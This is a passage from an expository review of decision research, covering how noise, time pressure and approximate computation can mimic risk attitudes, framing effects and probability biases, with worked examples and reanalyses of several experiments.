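In the noisy coding model, people's choices look risk averse even though they have no preference for avoiding risk. Sudeep Bhatia and Graham Loomes showed in 2017 that noise can mislead researchers in another way. If a person's attitude to risk fluctuates and their responses are also noisy, the two can together shift the average choice.

Suppose someone values an amount *x* at *x*ᵃ, where *a* is 0.5 on cautious days and 1.5 on bold days. The two kinds of day are equally common, so *a* averages 1, which is risk-neutral. The person chooses between €10 for certain and an even chance of €20. On a cautious day, the sure €10 is worth 3.2 and the gamble 2.2. On a bold day, they are worth 31.6 and 44.7. Without any other noise, the person takes the gamble half the time.

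If we add response noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the difference between the values, the noise often reverses the choice on cautious days, when the difference is only about 1. The person then takes the gamble on 43% of those days. On bold days the difference is 13, and they take it more than 99% of the time. Overall they take it 71% of the time and look fond of risk, although their attitude is neutral on average and the response noise is symmetrical. The size and direction of the distortion depend on how the noise compares with the utilities, so researchers inferring a preference from average choices have to model both kinds of noise.

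### Gambles with the risk removed

A direct way to look for such errors is to remove the risk and see whether the apparent risk preference remains. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described each gamble as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 boxes containing $25 each and ten empty ones. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

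In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of alternatives. The tasks most relevant here involved a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of either winning or losing $25. The fourfold pattern appeared in the lotteries and, on average, was 97% as strong in the mirrors. In both versions, people also demanded more than a dollar of gain to accept a dollar of loss, though this tendency was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation .62).

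Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. But the fourfold pattern was weaker, in both versions, among 113 university students who could earn five times as much, and stronger in people who decided quickly or answered the same question inconsistently. These results are consistent with people using an easy, approximate method when a careful valuation isn't worth the effort.

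Oprea mentions noisy coding as one possible method. A person whose estimate of "10 boxes in 100" is biased towards a more typical proportion will overvalue the set whether or not chance decides the payment. Oprea claims only that valuations of lotteries don't reliably reveal people's attitudes to risk, not that people have no real attitudes to risk.

### Were the participants confused?

In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Participants had answered four questions about how a lottery paid before valuing the lotteries, and four about how a mirror paid before valuing the mirrors. Three quarters of them got at least one question wrong. Among those who got them all right, the median valuation of a mirror was its correct value, while the median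 valuations of lotteries still followed the fourfold pattern.

Simonsohn presented further evidence on the research blog Data Colada. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave an answer that made no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount. In earlier experiments the figure was about 3%. Some participants probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries, and others may have answered carelessly. Careless answers can look like the fourfold pattern because they pull valuations towards the middle of the scale.

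Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants could retry until they were right and had no incentive to be right the first time. The share who got a mirror question wrong fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only about 10% consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. Oprea also objected to the use of medians. Among participants with no wrong answers, the average valuation of the mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as in the full sample. About three quarters of the errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

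That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would lean in the predicted direction at least as strongly as the errors that Oprea found. If people picked amounts from $0 to $25 at random, 90% of the picks would be too high for the 10% mirror and 75% would be too high for the 25% mirror. For the 75% and 90% mirrors, 75% and 90% of the picks would be too low, respectively. Random answers would also produce the correlation, since people who answer carelessly about mirrors probably do so about lotteries too. The averages therefore show that many people made lopsided errors, but not whether those errors came from a sensible approximation or from inattention.

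Asking people to choose between two options should help, because random answers then push the results towards 50% and can't create a preference for long shots. The results so far conflict. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries. In a later experiment by Wu, which Data Colada describes, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Even with lotteries, only about half the participants took the 10% one.

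The dispute is still open in 2026, but it is narrower than the titles suggest. Both sides accept that careless answers can be mistaken for a risk attitude and that earlier researchers paid too little attention to this. In a reply to the blog post, Oprea denied wanting to replace prospect theory with "complexity", since the theory may describe people's choices correctly whatever causes them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people in earlier experiments were nearly as confused as those in Oprea's.

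If people who understand the mirrors still misvalue them in the same way as lotteries, a dislike of risk can't be the cause. This result would fit noisy coding, which applies to any mixture of proportions and amounts. It would fit utility-weighted sampling less well, because that theory is about imagining outcomes that might happen, and a mirror has only one outcome. Sampling could explain the result only if people treated the boxes as possible outcomes.

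If Banki and colleagues are right, people who value the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 at exactly $2.50 typically value the lottery itself at more than that. They can evidently do the calculation, so an explanation based on limited computation must also account for why they value the lottery differently. A real liking for long shots would explain the difference. Khaw and colleagues could reply that the rule for a mirror spells out the arithmetic, while people judge a lottery more roughly. If so, telling people the average payoff of a lottery should bring their valuations closer to it. Oprea reports that earlier studies found little sign of this, and suggests that people who know the average still have to work out how much the risk matters to them.

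## What happens to biases when people are hurried

If people make errors because they stop thinking early, a tighter deadline should change those errors. The mechanisms described so far imply different changes.

| What hurry does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cuts a search short | Estimates stay closer to the starting point |
| Leaves time for fewer samples, which people combine with a prior | Probability judgments move closer to 50% |
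| Lowers the amount of evidence people require | Initial leanings count for more; without a leaning, people simply make more errors |
| Adds response noise | Answers scatter more, but the average shifts only where the scale has ends or people have to choose between options |
| Makes people switch to a simpler strategy | Biases grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the strategy |

With two options, random picks can only move the share choosing each one towards 50%, so a preference that grows stronger or reverses under time pressure must have another cause. A change of strategy is harder to rule out, because almost any result is consistent with some strategy.

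### Two errors in causal reasoning

Suppose a friend has a headache that can only have come from flu or drinking the night before. Each is present half the time, independently of the other, and each causes a headache half the time. Given the headache, the probability of flu is 71%. If the friend didn't drink, it must be flu, so the probability rises to 100%. If the friend did drink, that may account for the headache, and the probability of flu falls to 60%. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do much less of it than they should.

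The other error is to use information that should make no difference. Flu causes both fever and coughing. If flu is the only link between them, then once we know that the friend has flu, a cough doesn't change how likely they are to have a fever. But people tend to think it makes a fever more likely. This violates Markov independence, the rule that once a cause is known, its separate effects are irrelevant to each other.

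Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder explained both errors with a model called the mutation sampler, in which a person imagines complete cases, such as a friend with flu, fever and a cough, changing one feature at a time. The person starts with a case in which every feature is present or every feature is absent, and accepts or rejects each change by the same rule as in the anchoring model. The person then answers from the imagined cases that match the question, or says 50% if none do.

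A simplified version shows how stopping early violates independence. Suppose half of all people have flu, and that fever and coughing each occur in 75% of people with flu and 25% of people without it. The correct probability that a friend with flu has a fever is 75%, whether or not the friend has a cough. If a person imagines only the starting case, and the two possible starting cases are equally likely, the average judgment is 75% with a cough and 50% without. After one more step, the averages are 72% and 52%, and with many steps both approach 75%. Less time should therefore widen the gap between the two judgments.

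### Deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds

*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 41 students in Amsterdam. The students read how three features of a system (an economy, a society or the weather) affect each other. Some read, for example, that low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low retirement savings. The students then saw 32 cases that showed how strong the causal links were. Finally, they answered 27 questions about each system under each deadline, using a joystick to point to a probability between 0% and 100%.

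| | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (percentage points) | 14.5 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Average shift from the correct answer towards 50% (percentage points) | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

People were less accurate with less time, and slightly more conservative under the shortest deadline, but violations of independence did not grow. Kolvoort and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without an effect of the deadline. For causal systems like the one with flu, fever and coughing, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the deadline had no effect. For explaining away, they were 11 times as likely if it had no effect.

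The result for explaining away is weaker than it looks, because people hardly explained away at all, so their error could not have grown much. Learning that the other cause was absent should have raised their judgments by 28.6 points, but it raised them by only 0.5. Learning that it was present should have lowered them by 11.4 points, but they went up by 4.9.

The evidence on conservatism is also mixed. The effect of the deadline was significant in a conventional test, but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 9 to 1. Extra scatter in people's answers could also produce a small increase in conservatism, because when the correct answer is 100%, as it is for the friend with a headache who didn't drink, any error counts as conservatism.

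Kolvoort and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 37 people, who also rated their confidence after each answer. The deadline again had no detectable effect on violations of independence (48 to 1 against, for the same kinds of causal system) or on explaining away (12 to 1 against). This time it had no effect on conservatism either (21 to 1 against).

In both experiments, people gave more conservative answers when they took longer, at least under the shorter deadlines. If a longer response means more samples, a sampling model predicts the opposite. It seems more likely that people took longer over questions they found hard, then settled for an answer near 50% as time ran out. In the online experiment, the answers people felt less sure of were also closer to 50%.

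The researchers excluded 15 of the 41 students and 20 of the 37 online participants from the analysis. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone whose average error was above 18 points, which is the average error from always answering 50%. Such exclusion rates are not unusual for demanding tasks of this kind, and the rule makes it likely that the remaining participants understood the task. But it may also have removed the people whom the deadlines affected most, since large errors under a six-second limit would have raised their averages.

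Another possibility is that the deadlines didn't cut people's thinking by much. In the first experiment, participants missed a deadline only 19 times in total. But they answered faster and made larger errors when the limit was shorter, so the limits had some effect.

### Can the mutation sampler be repaired?

The mutation sampler predicts more conservatism under time pressure, because people who run out of time before imagining a relevant case will say 50%. But only about 5% of answers were within half a point of 50%, and this proportion did not depend on the deadline.

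Kolvoort and colleagues suggest giving the model a prior that favours answers near 50%, much like the imaginary cases in the Bayesian sampler. Fewer samples would then move answers towards 50% without putting them exactly there. The prior might also help with the independence violations. Fewer samples would widen the gap between the two judgments about fever, while the prior would pull both towards 50% and narrow it again. But it would be quite a coincidence if these two effects cancelled out at every deadline in both experiments.

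Alternatively, the three errors may not share a single cause. Kolvoort and colleagues point out that people could produce the independence violations and the failures to explain away by counting how many of the known features point towards "yes". Counting two features is so quick that a six-second limit wouldn't interrupt it. In that case, these two errors would come from a rule of thumb that people use even when they have plenty of time, and only conservatism would depend on how uncertain they are.

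### When random choices look like boldness

*Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) reports two experiments in which hurried people chose the riskier of two gambles slightly more often. In the first, with 43 participants, the proportion of riskier choices rose from 36% to 40% when people had two seconds to choose instead of 30. In the second, with 60 participants, it rose from 34% to 38% when people had about four seconds on average.

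Hurry can make people look bolder even if their attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose they pick at random on 29% of the hurried trials. Half of the random picks will be the riskier gamble, so the overall proportion of riskier choices rises from 36% to 0.71 × 36% + 0.29 × 50% = 40%. If people had started out choosing the riskier gamble 64% of the time, the same random picks would have made them look more cautious.

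To separate the two explanations, Olschewski and Rieskamp assumed that people value a gamble by its average payoff and its spread:

$$U = \text{average payoff} + \beta \times \text{standard deviation}$$

A negative β means that the person dislikes risk. The chance of choosing gamble *y* over gamble *x* is then

$$P(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{U(y)-U(x)}{\theta}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and θ measures how inconsistent the choices are. Time pressure raised θ from 0.15 to 0.32 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the second, but β did not reliably change in either. The choices themselves show the same thing. When the riskier gamble was much better on average, hurried people chose it less often than unhurried people did, and when it was much worse, they chose it more often.

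The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. When the riskier gamble was worse, people chose it 3% of the time without time pressure and 10% with it. When the safer gamble was worse, people chose it 17% of the time without pressure and 22% with it. Random picks on about 14% to 17% of the hurried trials would explain both increases. However, the choice of riskier gambles in general rose from 34% to 38% under pressure, and random picks at that rate would have raised it to only about 36% or 37%. This suggests that hurry caused more than occasional lapses, perhaps by also making people's valuations less precise, which would matter most when two gambles are close in value.

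Some people may have changed strategy instead. Olschewski and Rieskamp compared their formula with three simple strategies that look at one outcome of each gamble at a time and stop at the first clear difference. Under time pressure, the estimated proportion of people using one of these strategies rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, although the second increase could have been due to chance. The most common strategy was to compare the worst outcomes first, which usually leads to the safer choice. Even after allowing for these strategies, the researchers found that people who kept weighing everything did so less consistently when hurried.

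### Opposite results with losses

In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) gave 176 students either four seconds or a minute for each choice. The typical student took just under six seconds without time pressure and between two and two and a half seconds with it. Time pressure did not change how much students avoided risk with gains. With losses, students who had time mildly preferred risk, but hurried students avoided it. Noise does not explain this reversal, because random choices can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. The 2013 journal version reports the same pattern from two experiments.

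When a problem involved both gains and losses, hurried students became more reluctant to choose the only option that could lose money and more eager to choose the only option that could win any. Kocher and colleagues think the students may have simplified the problem to whether they would at least break even. Such a change of strategy can make the same person look more afraid of losses in one problem and more eager for gains in another.

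The researchers also showed half of the students the average payoff of every option. This brought their choices between mixed gambles closer to the highest average payoff, but it helped hurried students no more than the others. If hurried people choose badly because they don't have time to work out the averages, seeing them should have helped hurried students more.

An initial preference, held before considering any evidence, could also produce a reversal. *Stochastic representation decision theory* (2020) discusses earlier experiments in which the proportion of people choosing a low-risk gamble rose from below 50% to above 50% under time pressure. Decision field theory, which models preferences as building up while attention moves between possible outcomes, can reproduce this only if it includes an initial preference for one option. But that doesn't explain why the initial preference would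 favour the safe option with losses and have no effect with gains.

Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, got a different result with losses. In four experiments in Sweden, the United States and Austria, about 1,700 people chose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger amount or nothing. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering. The last experiment added a group with no time constraint.

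| Proportion of choices for the gamble | At most 7 seconds | Forced to wait | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, all four experiments | 60.8% | 67.3% | |
| Losses, all four experiments | 53.3% | 45.6% | |
| Gains, last experiment | 59.5% | 59.4% | 64.1% |
| Losses, last experiment | 45.3% | 39.5% | 45.4% |

Overall, people who answered quickly took fewer risks with gains and more risks with losses than people who had to wait. They were also less consistent. As the sure amount rose, 17% to 29% of them switched back and forth between it and the gamble, compared with 3% to 15% of those who waited. Kirchler and colleagues therefore estimated noise and attitude to risk separately, and found that both differed between the groups, though the difference in attitude was small. By their estimates, an even chance of losing $10 was as bad as a sure loss of $4.06 for people who answered quickly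 and $4.42 for people who waited. An even chance of winning $10 was as good as a sure gain of $4.58 for people who answered quickly and $4.72 for people who waited.

Noisy coding predicts this pattern if people perceive amounts less precisely when they hurry, since a stronger correction makes them more cautious with gains and less cautious with losses. But in the last experiment, hurried people gambled on losses exactly as often as people with no constraint, and the difference came from those who were forced to wait. The seven-second limit may not have hurried people much, given that the students in the study by Kocher and colleagues typically took less than six seconds without pressure. The limits in the two studies therefore may not have had the same effect, as only the shorter one clearly cut people's thinking time.

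Other studies have produced conflicting findings. Wegier and Spaniol, in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, found that time pressure made people less risk-seeking with losses, as Kocher and colleagues did. According to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (2017), most studies had found that hurried people take more risks with gains, and one found that they seek risk with gains and avoid it with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, collected 213 results from 83 papers published between 1981 and 2021. They attribute the conflict to differences in the kind of time limit, how noticeable and serious the possible bad outcomes were, and how vulnerable people were to them.

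Deadlines can also change who ends up in the analysis. Kocher and colleagues left out students who missed the deadline on any of the choices behind a given measure. A later study, *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, found that people differed a lot in how well they coped with time pressure, and that those who coped differed from the rest in their behaviour and personal traits. Some apparent effects of hurry may therefore come from comparing everyone in the relaxed group with only the quickest people in the hurried group.

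### What hurried people look at

Psychologists call the reversal described earlier the "framing effect". People take the sure option when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses, even though the outcomes are the same. For example, a person with 60 points can choose between a sure amount and a 25% chance of keeping all 60. The sure option can be worded as "keep 15 points" or "lose 45 points".

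Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, found that framing effects were stronger under time pressure. They reasoned that a deadline should weaken framing effects if these develop as people think, but strengthen them if they come from a quick emotional reaction that people later correct.

Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment while tracking people's eyes. The 45 participants had either one second or unlimited time.

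| | Unlimited time | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble ("keep" wording) | 52% | 34% |
| Chose the gamble ("lose" wording) | 64% | 64% |
| Looked at the gamble first ("keep" wording) | 42% | 32% |
| Looked at the gamble first ("lose" wording) | 58% | 60% |

The framing effect grew from 12 to 30 percentage points, entirely because people took the sure option more often when they read "keep". Random choices can't explain this, because they would have moved the 64% towards 50% and left the 52% almost unchanged.

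Hurried people chose after a single look on 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had unlimited time. When people looked at only one option, they nearly always chose it. The first look therefore matters much more under time pressure, and with the "keep" wording it went more often to the sure option. People could roughly tell a sure gain from a gamble without looking straight at it, because the options were pie charts with one shade of grey for keeping points and another for losing them.

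When hurried people looked at both options, they tended to choose the one they looked at second. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people accepted the first option if it was good enough and looked at the other only if it wasn't. This is very close to Simon's house seller, who takes the first acceptable offer. In support of this explanation, people were less likely to look at the second option when the first had a high average payoff, except when the first was a sure loss.

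This explanation does not require a conflict between emotion and reason, but the evidence for it is partly indirect because nobody controlled where people looked first. If people could recognise a sure gain in their peripheral vision, they might have preferred it before looking directly at it, and the preference would then have caused the look. A stronger test would show one option slightly before the other.

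In the second of two experiments in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people chose between a gamble and a sure option, one of which appeared half a second before the other. With a one-second limit, people chose the gamble 54% of the time when it appeared first and 41% of the time when the sure option did. The order made no clear difference without a time limit. This fits the idea that hurried people need less evidence to decide, so whatever they see first has more influence. However, the framing effect did not grow reliably under time pressure in this experiment (*p* = .10).

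In their first experiment, with 26 people, time pressure made the effect of wording much larger. The share choosing the gamble fell from 36% to 11% with the "keep" wording and rose from 49% to 85% with the "lose" wording. But some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The 49% is an average over trials with the sure option on the left and on the right, yet the paper elsewhere gives 69% and 57% for these, which are both higher. Also, the average times that hurried people spent looking at the two options add up to 1.1 seconds, although the limit was one second. The direction of the effect agrees with Guo and Roberts, but its size is doubtful.

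Deadlines do not always strengthen framing effects. Roberts and colleagues cite several studies that found the opposite, and suggest that format may matter. Time pressure has tended to increase framing effects when the options were pictures and to reduce them when people had to read more text, since people can't be influenced by wording they don't have time to read. Even so, *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* (2020) found in three studies that framing effects were smaller when people deliberated more, including on problems where both options had the same average payoff, so thinking longer could not reveal a better one.

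### Biases that need time to develop

Adding a third option can change which of two others people prefer. Suppose shoppers are choosing between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, better one. In the attraction effect, adding a camera that is slightly worse than the expensive one and costs slightly more leads more people to buy the expensive one, though few buy the added camera. In the compromise effect, adding a camera that is even better and more expensive makes the original expensive camera the middle option, and more people choose it.

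In 2012, Jonathan Pettibone tested both effects at four levels of time pressure and found that they were larger when people had more time. Decision field theory predicts this, because the third option influences the choice only through repeated comparisons with the others, which take time. If the effects came from a quick impression that people correct when they think longer, we would expect them to be smaller with more time.

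Random picks would also weaken both effects, since they dilute any preference. Researchers could check for this by counting how often people choose the camera that is worse in every respect. If hurry only adds random picks, people should choose that camera more often, by an amount that matches the loss of the attraction effect. If hurry prevents the comparisons, the attraction effect could disappear while people still mostly avoid that camera.

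In either case, Pettibone's result limits what early stopping can explain. Some inconsistent choices come from thinking more, so giving people more time won't prevent them.

### The conjunction fallacy and base rates

Under the Bayesian sampler, a deadline could increase or reduce the conjunction fallacy, depending on how many samples people draw for each judgment with and without the deadline. Nobody has measured those numbers. In the earlier example of a 10% event and an 8% conjunction, suppose hurry cuts the samples from five to two for the event and from two to one for the conjunction. The conjunction then gets the higher judgment 82% of the time instead of 65%. But if hurry cuts the samples from five to one for both, the conjunction gets the higher judgment 7% of the time instead of 22%, because the two judgments are now usually tied.

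Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, ran a preregistered study with 1,706 people. The problems tested for biases including the conjunction fallacy, probability matching and base-rate neglect, which is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, but many people think the chance is far higher. Across the problems, thinking fast clearly reduced accuracy, while thinking slowly brought little or no benefit over people's usual pace.

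We would expect this if most people already stop near the point where more thought no longer helps. But it would also happen if people didn't know the right rule, since someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result won't learn how by waiting. Lower accuracy under time pressure could come from random answers as easily as from a stronger bias.

### Which predictions held

The clearest result is that hurry makes people less consistent. Hurried people more often chose gambles that were worse in every respect, switched back and forth more and gave less accurate probabilities. But a lower threshold for evidence and response noise predict this equally well, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

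The evidence mostly supports the prediction that initial leanings count for more when people are hurried. Hurried people relied more on their first look and on whichever option appeared first, and with the "keep" wording their choices moved away from 50%. The main exception comes from the study by Roberts and colleagues, where time pressure did not change choices with the "lose" wording.

The prediction that a shorter search leaves people closer to their starting point failed in its most direct tests with deadlines. Violations of independence did not increase, and neither did anchoring in the studies by Röseler and colleagues. The best evidence for the prediction is still the effect of time costs in the bus experiments. Combining fewer samples with a prior should have made probability judgments more conservative, but conservatism increased only slightly in one experiment and not at all in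 the other.

Changes of strategy probably explain part of the rest, including the focus on breaking even, but they are also the easiest explanation to fit after the fact. For example, researchers can name a strategy that would produce the reversal with losses, but none of the mechanisms in the table predicted it in advance.

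## Telling limited computation from random error

Hurried people answer less consistently, but they would do so whether they stop thinking early or simply make more slips. To find out where inconsistency comes from, researchers ask the same person the same question several times. Suppose the correct answer is 30%. One person says 40% on three occasions, while another says 10%, 40% and 70%. Both average 40%, so they have the same bias, but their errors have different sizes:

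$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The total is 100 squared percentage points for the steady person and 100 + 600 = 700 for the erratic one. A faulty rule applied without noise would produce the steady answers but not the erratic ones.

The spread can also differ from question to question, depending on where the noise enters. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes sensory noise in addition to computational noise and response noise. Sensory noise enters before the thinking starts, as when someone misperceives the tilt of a line.

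When people answer the same question twice, they may remember their first answer and repeat it to save effort, which hides random error. They may also learn something in between and change their answer for a good reason, which looks like random error.

### Why people reverse their choices

Researchers have mostly used three models of error in choice. In the slip model, people know which option they prefer but pick the other one a fixed share *e* of the time. If they answer the same question twice, they contradict themselves with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), the chance that exactly one answer is a slip.

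In the value-error model, each option has a fixed value, and a new random error distorts it each time a person chooses. People should therefore reverse their choices more often when two options have similar values, and they do. Olschewski and Rieskamp's formula for risky choices, described earlier, is a model of this kind.

In the random-preference model, people calculate without error, but their attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next.

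Sanborn and colleagues cite a review in which people reversed about 25% of their choices between gambles with similar average payoffs. Some of these reversals may reflect a gradual change of taste, since people tend to choose less risky options as they repeat the task. But an analysis that allowed for this still found more than 14% of repeated choices inconsistent. In another experiment, choices were still substantially inconsistent between the 11th and 12th repetitions.

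People are much more consistent when one option is plainly better. For example, gamble A might offer a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, while gamble B offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. Economists say that A dominates B, because A is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. In two studies of such choices, the rates of inconsistency were 2.39% and 5.48%.

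The slip model can't explain both results. A reversal rate of 25% requires slips on 14.6% of choices, but rates of 2.39% and 5.48% require slips on only 1.2% and 2.8%.

The value-error model has trouble too. Gamble A pays £5.50 on average and B pays £4.50. If a person values gambles by their average payoff, the model predicts as many reversals between A and B as between A and a sure £4.50, because the difference is £1 in both cases. To avoid this prediction, the theorist has to add an assumption, such as that people check for dominance or that errors shrink when two options are easy to compare.

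The random-preference model explains the difference without such additions. For any utility function *u*, A is better than B by

$$0.05\,\big(u(30) - u(10)\big)$$

which is positive as long as £30 is worth more than £10. A change of mood therefore never makes B better. But if the person is cautious enough to prefer the sure £4.50 to A on 15% of occasions, they will reverse that choice about a quarter of the time. The model predicts no reversals at all between A and B, so it still needs a few slips to reach 2% to 5%.

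Noise in how people perceive amounts could have the same effect. Someone who misjudges £30 as £33 and uses that figure for both gambles will still choose A. So the evidence suggests that much of the noise enters before people compare the options, but it doesn't show whether that noise is in their tastes or their perceptions.

The same evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple sampling account. Suppose a person imagines one outcome of A and, independently, one outcome of B. A's outcome is better 21.0% of the time, B's is better 19.8% of the time, and the rest are ties. Someone who counted wins over a few such pairs would choose the worse gamble almost half the time. Sampling is compatible with the low rates of that choice only if people notice the dominance first, or link the outcomes they imagine for the two gambles.

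The rates of 2% to 5% probably depend on how easily people can see that one option dominates the other, since Olschewski and Rieskamp's unhurried participants chose a dominated safe gamble 17% of the time.

### Noise inside an inference

Error is hard to measure in choices between gambles because they have no agreed right answer. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used a task that does have a right answer. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, called cards, at about three per second, then judged which of two or three decks the cards had come from. Each deck favoured a certain tilt, but the tilts varied so widely that no single card could identify the deck with certainty. The ideal method is to work out how strongly each card supports each deck and add up the results.

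The number of cards separates response noise from the rest. Response noise enters once, after the last card, while the other kinds enter with every card. For *n* cards, the variance of the final balance of evidence is roughly

$$n\,(\sigma^2_{\text{sensory}} + \sigma^2_{\text{computational}}) + \sigma^2_{\text{response}}$$

In the experiment, the variance of the noise grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. Noise that entered with each card would produce this pattern, with eight times as much variance after 16 cards as after two. Noise in the response would not grow with the number of cards, so it could not be the main source.

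Sensory and computational noise both grow with the number of cards, but they distort the evidence differently. Misperceiving a card's tilt changes the evidence for all the decks together, by an amount that depends on the tilt, whereas computational noise affects the evidence for each deck separately. To explain the errors by sensory noise alone, Drugowitsch and colleagues had to assume that people could barely distinguish tilts 19 degrees apart with two decks and 23 degrees apart with three, although the same kind of pattern was used with two decks as with three.

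A second experiment measured sensory noise directly. On half the trials, participants heard a tone with the last card and had to classify only that card. Their threshold for telling tilts apart on these trials was 2.4 degrees. If sensory noise alone had caused the errors on the ordinary trials, the threshold would have been 21 degrees. When the researchers fitted all three sources together, they attributed 89% of the variability to the inference in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

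Some of the errors attributed to inference so far could come from a faulty rule applied consistently. To test this, a third experiment showed participants every sequence of cards twice, at different times, without their knowing. A faulty rule would lead to the same wrong answer both times, while noise could lead to different ones. Consistent errors accounted for 33% of the total inefficiency with two decks and 37% with three. About two thirds was random, and sensory and response noise together made up less than a tenth of the total. Participants made consistent errors partly because they gave too much weight to recent cards and to cards that were almost vertical or horizontal.

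A slow change in a person's strategy would also look like random error in this analysis. Such a change is unlikely, though, because the split between consistent and random error was about the same whether repetitions were close together or far apart.

This is the best evidence that noise arises in the thinking itself, but it is weaker evidence for mental sampling. Drugowitsch and colleagues modelled the noise as a normally distributed error in each step of the calculation, which imprecise neurons could produce. Sanborn and colleagues mention a later comparison of models for perceptual tasks, in which simple sampling came third. Participants also had no control over the pace. If the noise comes from limited computation, it should shrink when the cards appear more slowly or correct answers earn more.

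### The spread of probability judgments

In the probability theory plus noise model, people misread samples, while in the Bayesian sampler they add imaginary cases. Both models predict the same average judgments for single events and conjunctions, but Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* that they predict different amounts of variation in repeated judgments.

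When a person uses five samples to judge an event they regard as impossible, the Bayesian sampler with a prior of strength 1 always counts no favourable cases, so it always answers (0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 14%. Probability theory plus noise gives the same average only if the person misreads one sample in seven, which makes the count vary by chance. The person then says 0% on 46% of occasions, 20% on 39% and something higher on the rest. These answers have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

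The table shows the same comparison for other events.

| Probability in the person's mind | Average judgment in both models | Standard deviation, misread samples | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 16 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 21% | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 22 points | 16 points |

The general result follows from the variance of a count. If people misread samples, each one looks favourable with a probability equal to the average judgment *m*. The proportion that look favourable in *N* samples therefore has variance

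$$\frac{m(1-m)}{N}$$

In the Bayesian sampler, each sample is favourable with the original probability *p*, and the person divides the count by *N* + 2*b* instead of *N*. The variance is *Np*(1 − *p*)/(*N* + 2*b*)². Writing *d* for *b*/(*N* + 2*b*) and expressing *p* in terms of *m* gives

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{N} - \frac{d(1-d)}{N}$$

Both models predict that plotting the variance of each judgment against *m*(1 − *m*) gives a straight line with a slope of 1/*N*. The line passes through zero if people misread samples, and lies below zero at its left end if they add imaginary cases. A researcher can therefore estimate the number of samples and the strength of the prior without knowing what probabilities people have in mind.

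If response noise has a constant size, the variance should instead be about the same everywhere. The averaging rule for conjunctions, described earlier, predicts the same if ordinary response noise is added. Typing errors and misunderstandings add variance, which raises the line, so they make imaginary cases harder to detect rather than producing false evidence of them.

Sundh and colleagues applied the test to four experiments in which people answered every question three times. Two were Zhu and colleagues' experiments on English weather. The other two were new, and their questions were about weather again in Experiment 3 and about future events, such as an early UK general election, in Experiment 4.

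| Experiment | People | Left end of the line | Estimated samples | Strength of prior | People with a clearly negative left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 21 |
| 2 | 84 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 3 | 69 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 27 |
| 4 | 111 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 24 |

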